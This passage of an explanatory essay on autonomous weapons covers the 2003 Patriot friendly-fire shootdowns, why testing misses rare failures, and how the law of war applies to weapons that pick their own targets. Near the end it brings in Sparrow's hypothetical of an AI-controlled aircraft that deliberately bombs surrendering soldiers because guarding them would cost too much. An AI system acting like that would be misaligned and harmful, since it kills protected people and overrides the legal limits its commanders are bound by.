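The reply is convincing about responsibility but much less convincing about testing. An officer can be fully answerable for a strike and still have relied on software that nobody had properly tested. A government could require targeting software to pass the same tests as weapons without classifying it as a weapon. Those tests would need to cover the reviewers too, because "a person still decides" is partly a factual claim about how often people reject bad proposals. A high approval rate does not disprove that claim, since the proposals may have been good. An army could test it during exercises by adding some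 proposals it knows to be false and counting how many its officers approve.

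## How do these weapons fail, and can testing show it beforehand?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in under two weeks, killing three airmen. An exercise with planted false targets would have shown how readily those crews trusted their software, but it would have revealed only part of what went wrong.

### The Tornado

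Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the software of a nearby Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what followed. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

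The Patriot software recognised missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

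The inquiry also blamed the Tornado's IFF, which had probably lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the surrounding air traffic. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without a direct link to headquarters, and a person still decided to fire.

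### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, describes the arrangement in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Batteries left the software in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but kept their launchers on standby. The software could not fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready.

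On 2 April, two U.S. Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, flying back to their carrier. A battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which relays the official summary, the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident".

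Riggs (2004) reports in *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation based partly on unnamed sources, that the second battery's screen showed its crew a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on their own position. With seconds left, an officer in the command centre ordered the launchers brought to ready status. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired at once and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crew could have pressed a tab on the screen to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

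About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also began showing the second F/A-18 as a missile. Its officers had more time. They held their fire despite orders to launch, according to Riggs, and looked more closely at the flight data.

The accounts of White's death conflict. In the official version, crews mistook his F/A-18 for a missile and the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's, radar interference created a false missile track, and when the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for that missile, it found White's aircraft instead. Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, whereas Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. The battalion's data recorders were broken, so investigators had little evidence to settle the matter.

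### Machine, interface and procedure

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error | Missile criteria that a descending jet could meet; an IFF that failed without warning | A missile track with no missile |
| Interface error | A missile symbol for a friendly jet, with nothing to prompt a second look | "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode; the speed data were behind a tab |
| Poor procedure | Missing IFF codes, weak links to headquarters, training to trust the system | Earlier false tracks not shared with other units |

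Each kind of error needs a different fix. Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado, but they would not have stopped officers from misunderstanding an order. The standby rule was meant to catch machine errors, but it created the confusion over "ready".

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, blamed the IFF system, poor data exchange between air defences, and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating. The design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, all successfully or probably so, amid 41,000 coalition flights. The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

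### Conditions the designers did not expect

Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to crowded skies from the beginning. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No airliners or returning bombers flew at that altitude, and commanders would have tolerated many more mistakes in a nuclear war.

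Software that learns from examples has a similar weakness. A recogniser trained on pictures of tanks in summer fields may miss the same tanks under snow, or mistake a combine harvester for a tank if its training pictures included no harvesters. It may also give the harvester a high confidence score, so raising the confidence threshold will not reliably prevent the error.

An enemy can create such conditions on purpose, by making military equipment look harmless or by making something else fit the target profile. At best the weapon wastes a shot, and at worst it attacks civilians or friendly troops. People fall for decoys too, but they may become suspicious after seeing several identical ones, while a weapon with a fixed profile will keep responding the same way.

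A correct identification can also go out of date. Soldiers surrender, crews abandon vehicles, and friendly troops capture radars. Suppose each radar site has a 2% chance per hour of being captured or otherwise ceasing to be a lawful target. By the end of a nine-hour search, there is about a 17% chance that a given site is no longer a lawful target. A radar's signal might be the same before and after its capture.

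### When nobody stops the weapon

Designers often rely on a person being able to call off an attack, which requires a working communication link and someone who knows there is a reason to stop. If jamming breaks the link, the weapon must either continue or abort, and its designers have to choose which. Aborting is safer for bystanders, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon just by jamming it.

Even when the link works, the person in charge may not give the order to stop firing. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. One crew ejected as a missile approached, and a second missile passed just behind the other jet. Someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), on the Navy's investigation, reports that the officer responsible gave no order to hold or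 cease fire for almost five minutes.

Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. The Army board thought the officer in the F/A-18 case had enough evidence to do so, but Hawley calls that judgement hindsight. If everyone in the command centre believed the target was a missile, being able to abort would not have helped White, the pilot.

### How two defences can start a fight

In the third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot in 2003, an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it near Najaf. The missile destroyed the radar's dish but hurt nobody, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know the radar was American. Each side's equipment had treated the other as a threat.

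That exchange ended after one shot. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides might keep firing. Suppose each side's software answers every shot with an average of 1.5 shots, two seconds later. The tenth reply to a single mistaken shot would then come after 20 seconds and consist of about 58 shots. If each shot drew only 0.8 shots in reply, the exchange would die out after about five shots in all. Whether a mistaken shot escalates into a battle may therefore depend on a setting that both sides thought was reasonable when they chose it.

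There is no well-documented case of two opposing autonomous weapons escalating like this, and the numbers are invented. But ordinary testing would probably not reveal the danger, because neither side can test its weapon against the other's actual software. Commanders can limit how many shots a weapon may fire without new approval, or keep forces far enough apart that one stray shot does not threaten anyone. However, a ship under real missile attack can't wait for approval, and from its sensors alone it may be unable to tell a real attack from the other side's automatic reply to a mistake.

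### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Suppose 1,000 crews each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day, independently of one another. They will make about 10 mistakes a day and almost never more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 autonomous weapons run the same software, which has a flaw that the weather or the enemy's behaviour triggers on one day in a hundred. All 1,000 weapons fail on that day, and none fail on the other 99. The average is still 10 a day, but an army can cope with 10 mistakes a day much more easily than 1,000 at once.

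The U.S. Navy had a mild case of this in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled in the water, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. Idling is a fairly safe way to fail, although the boats became a hazard to other vessels. A shared fault in targeting software could make every weapon running it attack the wrong thing at the same time.

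Agreement between machines is also weaker evidence when they share software, just as a second look with the same sensor adds little. The Patriot crews near Karbala treated a second report as strong confirmation, though it came from the same kind of radar and software as the first.

People's errors are not fully independent either, since the Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the system. But the crew to the south, with the same software and training, held fire. Such variation is a nuisance to commanders who want uniform performance, but it may have saved the second pilot. The clear advantage of copied software is that engineers who find a flaw can repair every weapon with one update. By contrast, Hawley found that the Army still had not fully corrected its crews' training more than a decade after 2003.

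### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,700 trials.

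| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a weapon failing 1 time in 1,000 has such a record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A weapon that fails once in every 1,000 uses would get through 100 trials without a failure nine times out of ten. Even that failure rate may be far too high. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 coalition flights during the war, or about 1 in 20,500. An exercise with 3,000 friendly flights and the same failure rate would have had an 86% chance of ending without a shootdown. Testers would need about 61,500 flights without a shootdown to show that the rate was lower than in the war.

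The Defense Science Board points out that, with around 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Over two million observations, a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong engagement each time would have produced two shootdowns on average.

### Why war breaks the arithmetic

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a weapon wrongly engages something once in 10,000 trials in clear air but once in 20 in thick dust. If 1% of the tests take place in dust, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,700. In a campaign where 30% of engagements take place in dust, the same weapon's failure rate is about 1 in 66. An enemy who discovers the weakness will try to fight in dust as often as possible, which pushes the rate towards 1 in 20.

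The trials may also be less independent than they look. Running 3,000 tests over the same 30 landscapes gives much less information than running 3,000 tests in separate places, because a weapon that handles a landscape well once will probably do so again. After a major software update, the old trials are evidence about an earlier version of the weapon. Testers can reuse some of the results, but only by arguing that the update did not affect them.

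Patriot's ghost tracks illustrate how test conditions can differ from those in the field. Before the war, a senior commander told Riggs that he was comfortable with the new version after "numerous test shots". Once the batteries were in Kuwait, their screens began to show missiles that did not exist, and soldiers said they had never seen anything like it. A trainer from Raytheon, the manufacturer, could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. One analyst thought that each of the many radars was reporting its own track and confusing the computer. If so, trials with a single battery would not have produced the false tracks, however many were run.

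Yet the shootdowns were partly foreseeable. The Defense Science Board noted that the IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode. He reports that operational tests before 2003 produced some of the same kinds of incident. In his experience, specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but bad at predicting when or how often. Testing had shown the Army what kinds of error to expect, but the Army did not act on that knowledge.

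### What simulation, staged release and records can add

Simulation lets testers run thousands of cases that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, says a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because it could present the aircraft with dense enemy defences. DOT&E also found gaps in the ability of real test ranges to test long-range attacks coordinated over a network, which is how many autonomous weapons would fight. But a simulator contains only the effects its designers know about and include. If they left out radar interference, even a million simulated battles would not reproduce the tracks that appeared in Kuwait.

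An army can also release a weapon in stages. The software might first run alongside a human crew and record what it would have attacked, without being able to fire. This provides trials in real conditions at little risk. The army could then let the weapon fire over empty sea, and extend its use only to places where its record is good.

Patriot went through something like stages, but the Army drew the wrong lesson from them. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to that mode because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with the results and relied more on automation afterward. The hits were evidence only that Patriot could hit missiles, and nobody seems to have given much weight to the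 close calls, which were the evidence about the risk to friendly aircraft.

Close calls can help only if somebody records and shares them. According to an internal Army report that Riggs describes, a Patriot battery in Jordan had trouble with false tracks before the invasion, but the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines never received the information. The report concluded that sharing it could have reduced the problem. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from failures. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in its public report on the *Gettysburg*.

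For some recent failures, the public record comes from journalists. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled in a U.S. Navy test off California, and that another had rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error. These were faults of navigation and control, not targeting. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary of the two accidents. Such a record can show that a type of failure happens, but not how often, because it doesn't count the tests in which nothing went wrong.

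Several official bodies want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life. The Defense Science Board (2024) called for it to extend beyond the buying process, and GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, recommended repeated rounds of tests, digital replicas of the equipment and continuing advice from users. But GAO also found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how broadly and deeply the Pentagon's test office can oversee new weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's concern, from the same audit, that new weapons may reach troops before the office can catch their problems.

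### Would people do any better?

People also kill their own side and civilians by mistake when they control every shot. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people (GAO 1997). *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defences, examines the *Vincennes* case alongside two later mistaken shootdowns, of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020.

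A human, the captain, also made the decision aboard the *Gettysburg*, and the Navy's investigation called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. His crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's IFF and its data link with other forces had been failing for weeks, much as similar systems had around the Patriot batteries 21 years earlier. Software receiving the same bad data might have made the same mistake, or it might have held fire because fatigue and the expectation of an attack would not have affected it.

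The war with Iran has added more cases. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, which would make this a pilot's error. On 4 December, another American aircraft brought down a U.S. F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The military's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting", according to Pitas and Lang's *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will now use that phrase instead of "friendly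 fire". It is too early to say what part software played.

These cases show that a human decision does not guarantee that a weapon is safe. They cannot show whether people or machines perform worse, because a list of disasters leaves out their correct decisions. Error rates also depend on the denominator, so critics and defenders of automation could each quote an accurate figure. Patriot's two shootdowns were 18% of its 11 engagements in 2003 but 0.005% of coalition flights.

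A fair comparison would give crews and software the same recorded situations, with the same sensor data and the same time to decide. It would also test crews working with the software, since armies would often use it that way. Researchers would count wrong engagements per friendly or civilian object present. They would also count missed attackers, because a defence that never fired would have no wrong engagements but would stop no attacks. The situations would have to include broken IFF, crowded skies and deception, about as often as they would occur in war.

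A study comparing how often crews and software wrongly fire would have to be large. If crews wrongly fired in 2 of every 1,000 cases and software in 1, researchers would need to test each on about 23,500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get that many by replaying recordings, but crews who know nobody can die may behave differently from crews who are afraid. Nobody appears to have published a comparison on this scale. The result would probably vary with the task. Software may well do better against missiles over open sea and worse on a road where soldiers and refugees are travelling together. Even where the software had the lower average error rate, a commander would need to know how many weapons could fail at once.

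## Which judgments does the law of war leave to people?

A weapon can make fewer mistakes than a human crew and still be used in an unlawful attack. The law of war governs what people expected and checked before a strike as well as what the strike hit. A commander who launches without checking for civilians breaks the law even if there happen to be none.

Most of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the reference article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The ICRC regards distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The Pentagon's manual includes all three.

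A commander might send five loitering munitions to search a valley for two hours. Each would dive, without further approval, into any vehicle that matched the target profile of an enemy tank. A road runs through the valley, and a bus might come along it.

### Distinction

Article 48 requires armed forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank contributes by its nature, while a bus carrying soldiers to the front contributes by its use and stops contributing when it goes back to carrying civilians. If attackers doubt whether a normally civilian object is serving the enemy, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that it is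 not.

A gunner judges what a vehicle is when he fires at it, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge vehicles that nobody has seen yet. If the weapon can strike at any time in the next two hours, the commander must have good reason at launch to believe that whatever triggers a strike will be a military objective at that moment. This is usually a reasonable belief about tanks, although a tank that its crew has abandoned may no longer qualify. It is not reasonable about a bus carrying soldiers, because they could get off before the strike. This is why the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

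A munition might also mistake an ordinary bus for a tank. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon the user cannot direct at a specific military objective. In the ICRC's view, a launch is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, or doesn't know what else might trigger them. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (United States, 2019) requires the commander to intend to hit military objectives and the weapon to select them with "sufficient reliability".

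Neither standard sets a numerical threshold. If 50 civilian vehicles used the road during the search, a recogniser that wrongly flagged 2% of them would flag one on average. A commander who knew those figures could hardly call a resulting strike on a civilian vehicle unforeseeable.

### Proportionality

Suppose a munition correctly recognises a tank, but the bus is passing beside it. The attack satisfies the rule of distinction because its target is the tank. Article 51(5)(b) still prohibits the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In that case, Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on the attack not to launch it.

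The attacker therefore has to estimate who will be near the target, what the explosion will do to them, and what destroying the target will gain. Foreseeable indirect harm, such as the loss of a town's water supply, also counts. There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gain, so two careful officers with the same facts may disagree.

Proportionality is the hardest of the three rules for an autonomous weapon to apply because the military advantage of an attack depends on a plan that the weapon's sensors cannot detect. Suppose the tanks threaten a bridge that the commander's troops will cross at noon. At 11:00, destroying one of them might save the crossing. If headquarters cancels the crossing at 11:30, destroying the same tank offers much less advantage, and harm to the bus that might have been lawful half an hour earlier may be excessive, although nothing in the valley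 has changed. A munition that carries a value for each tank, set at launch, would attack on the basis of the abandoned plan. Headquarters could send a new value by radio if the link worked, but a person would still have to choose it.

The main reply is that the commander makes this judgment at launch, for a limited area and time. The United States compares this with laying anti-tank mines, which an army can do lawfully without knowing which tank will set one off. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), by Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists factors the commander should consider. These include how many civilians and military targets are likely to be in the area during the operation, how well the weapon distinguishes between them, how dangerous each engagement would be to civilians, and how the operation would help friendly forces.

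This reply works if the plan is stable for as long as the weapon is active. It doesn't settle what the commander should weigh. Suppose each of the five strikes has a 2% chance of killing 30 people in a passing bus. The expected number of civilian deaths is 5 × 0.02 × 30 = 3. A commander might reasonably judge that this is not excessive for stopping five tanks. But in about one operation in ten (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%), at least one strike kills 30 people to destroy a single tank. A pilot who saw the bus beside that tank would probably have to hold fire.

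Whether the average is the right figure depends on what counts as an attack. The United States has the commander weigh the risk from activating the weapon against the expected advantage, which allows the commander to use the average. It also notes that activation may be only part of an attack, or no attack at all. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, so every possible strike has to be lawful.

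Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they assess military advantage for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that share one objective, such as destroying the radars of an air-defence network, if the attack has defined limits. The five strikes in the valley might qualify because they all protect the same crossing.

Taken literally, the ICRC's standard might forbid the launch because of a small chance that one bus will arrive, and few conventional bombardments could meet it. An artillery crew also accepts some risk that a bus will arrive during the minute or so that the shell is in the air. But averaging expected harm across possible strikes becomes harder to defend the longer the weapon searches. Over two hours, a low average can include strikes that no commander would have approved individually.

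### Precautions

Attackers can perform most of the duties in Article 57 before launch. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. In the valley, the commander could look up when the bus runs and launch after the last one, or attack the tanks while they are parked away from the road.

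The commander may also rely on software to help verify a target. The United States judges whether this is reasonable by how often the software mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what the other evidence indicates, and how urgent the decision is. That standard counts against the reported handling of the school in Minab, because commanders' databases contained alerts that the intelligence on targets was out of date.

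Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must also call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Suppose the bus enters the valley 40 minutes after launch. An officer watching over a working link must call off any strike that would cause excessive harm. If the munitions have no link, nobody learns about the bus, and one could argue that nothing has "become apparent".

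Under that reading, an army could reduce its obligations by choosing a weapon it cannot watch. The ICRC answers that the choice of weapon is itself a precaution, so a commander may have to use one that allows a person to intervene if that is feasible. An automatic shut-off or a better sensor does not by itself fulfil the duty.

The same duty can also favour autonomy. The United States argues that if the realistic alternatives are a minefield or an artillery barrage, using an autonomous weapon that distinguishes targets better might be a precaution the attacker ought to take. Both arguments seem right, because what the duty requires depends on which weapons are available and what each would probably do to the people on the road.

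### People who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 prohibits attacks on people who are hors de combat, or out of the fight. This means anyone in the enemy's power, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they don't fight on or try to escape. The rule applies when the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, that a person is out of the fight. Article 40 prohibits denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

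If the crew of a damaged tank climbs out with hands raised, a munition designed to target tanks is not designed to target them, although it may kill them if it hits the tank they have just left. A weapon designed to target soldiers would have to recognise the surrender, but in its sensor data, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to fire. Even people disagree on the signs of surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium regard a white flag as an offer to surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate.

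Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognise. They may lie motionless, wave incoherently from pain, or crawl towards the enemy in search of a medic. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if he does it for money but can temporarily be a lawful target if he does it to help the enemy, though the theft would look the same on camera in either case.

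A tank usually stays a military objective for hours, but a soldier can become protected within seconds, after the commander has made every judgment possible before launch. This is the strongest legal reason for treating weapons aimed at people differently. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations of the law of war, and it wants states to ban them. In an August 2026 paper, it proposes wording that would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. It also warns that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. On 3 December, the ICRC renewed its call for a ban in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog.

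One objection is that artillery shells cannot recognise surrender either. The law does not forbid shelling a trench merely because someone in it may have raised their hands, since a gun crew miles away could not know. A drone with a camera might detect raised hands that the gun crew would miss.

But a weapon that examines people closely enough to select one of them collects information that the gun crew lacks. An army that built it to detect soldiers but not surrender could not easily argue that the surrender was impossible to recognise. The ICRC says that using such a weapon may be a denial of quarter, depending on the circumstances, especially if an army uses them in swarms that strike people who are already out of the fight. Kokhanovskyy's unconfirmed account of Ukrainian drones that would kill everything they found in an area describes this kind of use.

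### Is the existing law enough?

The two camps agree on more than their public statements suggest. In 2019, the UN expert group, which works by consensus and includes the United States, concluded that the law of war imposes obligations on people and states, "not machines", and that human judgment is essential to ensuring that these weapons comply with that law. The camps still disagree about when people must exercise that judgment, how much those people must know, and whether states need new rules to require it.

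The United States considers the existing rules a comprehensive framework. In its view, they already prohibit any weapon that cannot distinguish targets, whatever technology it uses, and require the commander's judgment at launch to be reasonable. It also argues that new prohibitions could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the ones they replace. Other states have joined the United States in this position. Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were among the sponsors that resubmitted the 2023 draft articles in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

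Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes further than the American government, arguing that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, and that machines may one day perform it as well as people or better. He adds that states disagree too widely for anyone to claim that the law already requires human judgment in selecting targets.

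The treaty's wording counts against Jensen's argument, because Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters in the 1970s surely meant people. His argument is more persuasive as a case for changing the law if machines become good enough. It offers little help to a commander whose munitions have no information about the crossing at noon.

The ICRC holds that the law of war requires judgments about a specific context, which a user who does not know the target, time or place cannot fully make. It says existing law already implies strict limits on where, when and against what these weapons may operate. It wants states to write those limits into a treaty because states disagree about what existing law requires. It also argues that bans have worked best when states agreed on them before anyone used the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995. Stop Killer Robots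 (2026), which campaigns for such a treaty, counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules, though a country can support a treaty without accepting the ICRC's reading of existing law.

The American position is convincing on the general principles, since no one has identified a type of autonomous weapon to which distinction or proportionality would not apply. It is less convincing on how to apply them, because phrases such as "sufficient reliability" let each government decide how often its weapons may misidentify a civilian vehicle as a military target. A new treaty could set clearer limits, but states would have to agree on them, which can take years, as it did with landmines. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most did not ban anti-personnel mines until 1997.

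### Weapon reviews

Article 36, the source of the duty to review new weapons, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They might approve the munitions for use against tanks in an empty desert but not in a valley with a bus route. The approval therefore depends on instructions that tell troops its conditions.

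Those conditions can fail when an army changes how it uses a weapon. The United States warns of problems if troops search for targets with an autonomous function that developers designed and tested for hitting a target an operator has chosen. A software update could bring about this change in Ukrainian drones with last-stage guidance.

The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again after any modification that changes its function or effects, including changes that result from machine learning. A reviewer must also be able to understand and predict what the weapon will do. These requirements are hard to meet for software that engineers revise every few weeks. Tests can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but Article 36 does not set an acceptable rate.

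Article 36 also does not require states to publish their reviews or let outsiders check them. Two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition, and the public might never learn of either. The ICRC considers reviews essential but not a substitute for agreed international limits.

### Who is liable when a strike is unlawful?

Suppose one of the munitions hits the bus and kills everyone aboard. Prosecutors can try people for crimes, and other states can hold the attacking state responsible for breaking its obligations, but no court can try the munition. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the UN expert group, states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

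| Who | Possible basis for liability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Meant to hit civilians, or launched knowing that the civilian harm would be excessive | May have honestly trusted the weapon |
| Operator | Knowingly set the weapon to attack civilians, or obeyed a plainly unlawful order | May know the settings but not the plan |
| Developer | Knowingly helped someone commit a crime, or sold a defective product | Did the work long before the attack; courts may shield military contractors |
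| State | Its armed forces broke the law of war | Victims often have no court to go to |

Article 85 makes the worst violations grave breaches, which states must prosecute, but only if the attacker acted wilfully and, for excessive harm, knew what would happen. Some courts have treated recklessness as wilful, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. A commander who had read a test report showing that the munitions often mistake buses for tanks could face prosecution, while one who had read a reassuring but inaccurate report probably would not.

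Under Article 86, commanders are also liable for failing to prevent crimes that they knew, or had reason to know, their subordinates were committing. This rule applies only if a person under the commander committed a crime, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit one.

Suits against manufacturers face other obstacles. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. Four years later, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

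That payment came from the state, often the most realistic source of compensation. Article 91 makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A claimant need not prove that any individual had a guilty mind, but there must still have been a violation. If the reviewers, the commander and the operator all acted reasonably and the munition failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, the passengers' deaths may be a lawful accident.

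*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns of an accountability gap when AI takes part in value judgments. Part of this gap predates AI, since a bomb with a faulty fin can kill people without anyone having committed a crime. Autonomous weapons could widen it, because more of the deaths would result from software behaviour that no individual intended or knew about. The six states' draft is meant to close the gap by prohibiting weapons designed to carry out engagements for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. This assigns responsibility in principle, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew.

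Better records would help with that. The United States suggests that weapons keep automatic logs, and that software flag unusual engagements for investigation, much as banks flag suspicious payments. A log can show that the munition classified the bus as a tank, but not whether the commander had seen the bus timetable. Investigators would also need a record of the judgment at launch, including the expected civilian traffic, the plan that made the tanks valuable targets, and the test results the commander relied on.

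## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill?

Many critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it attacked only people whom soldiers could lawfully attack and made no more mistakes than soldiers do. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the United Nations, said the overriding consideration was whether letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong. If it is, he argued, no level of technical competence can justify it. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, still lists accountability gaps and moral qualms about machines taking lives among the main issues in the field.

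### Who could fairly take the blame?

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no malfunction. The machine has full knowledge of the situation and a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues roughly as follows:

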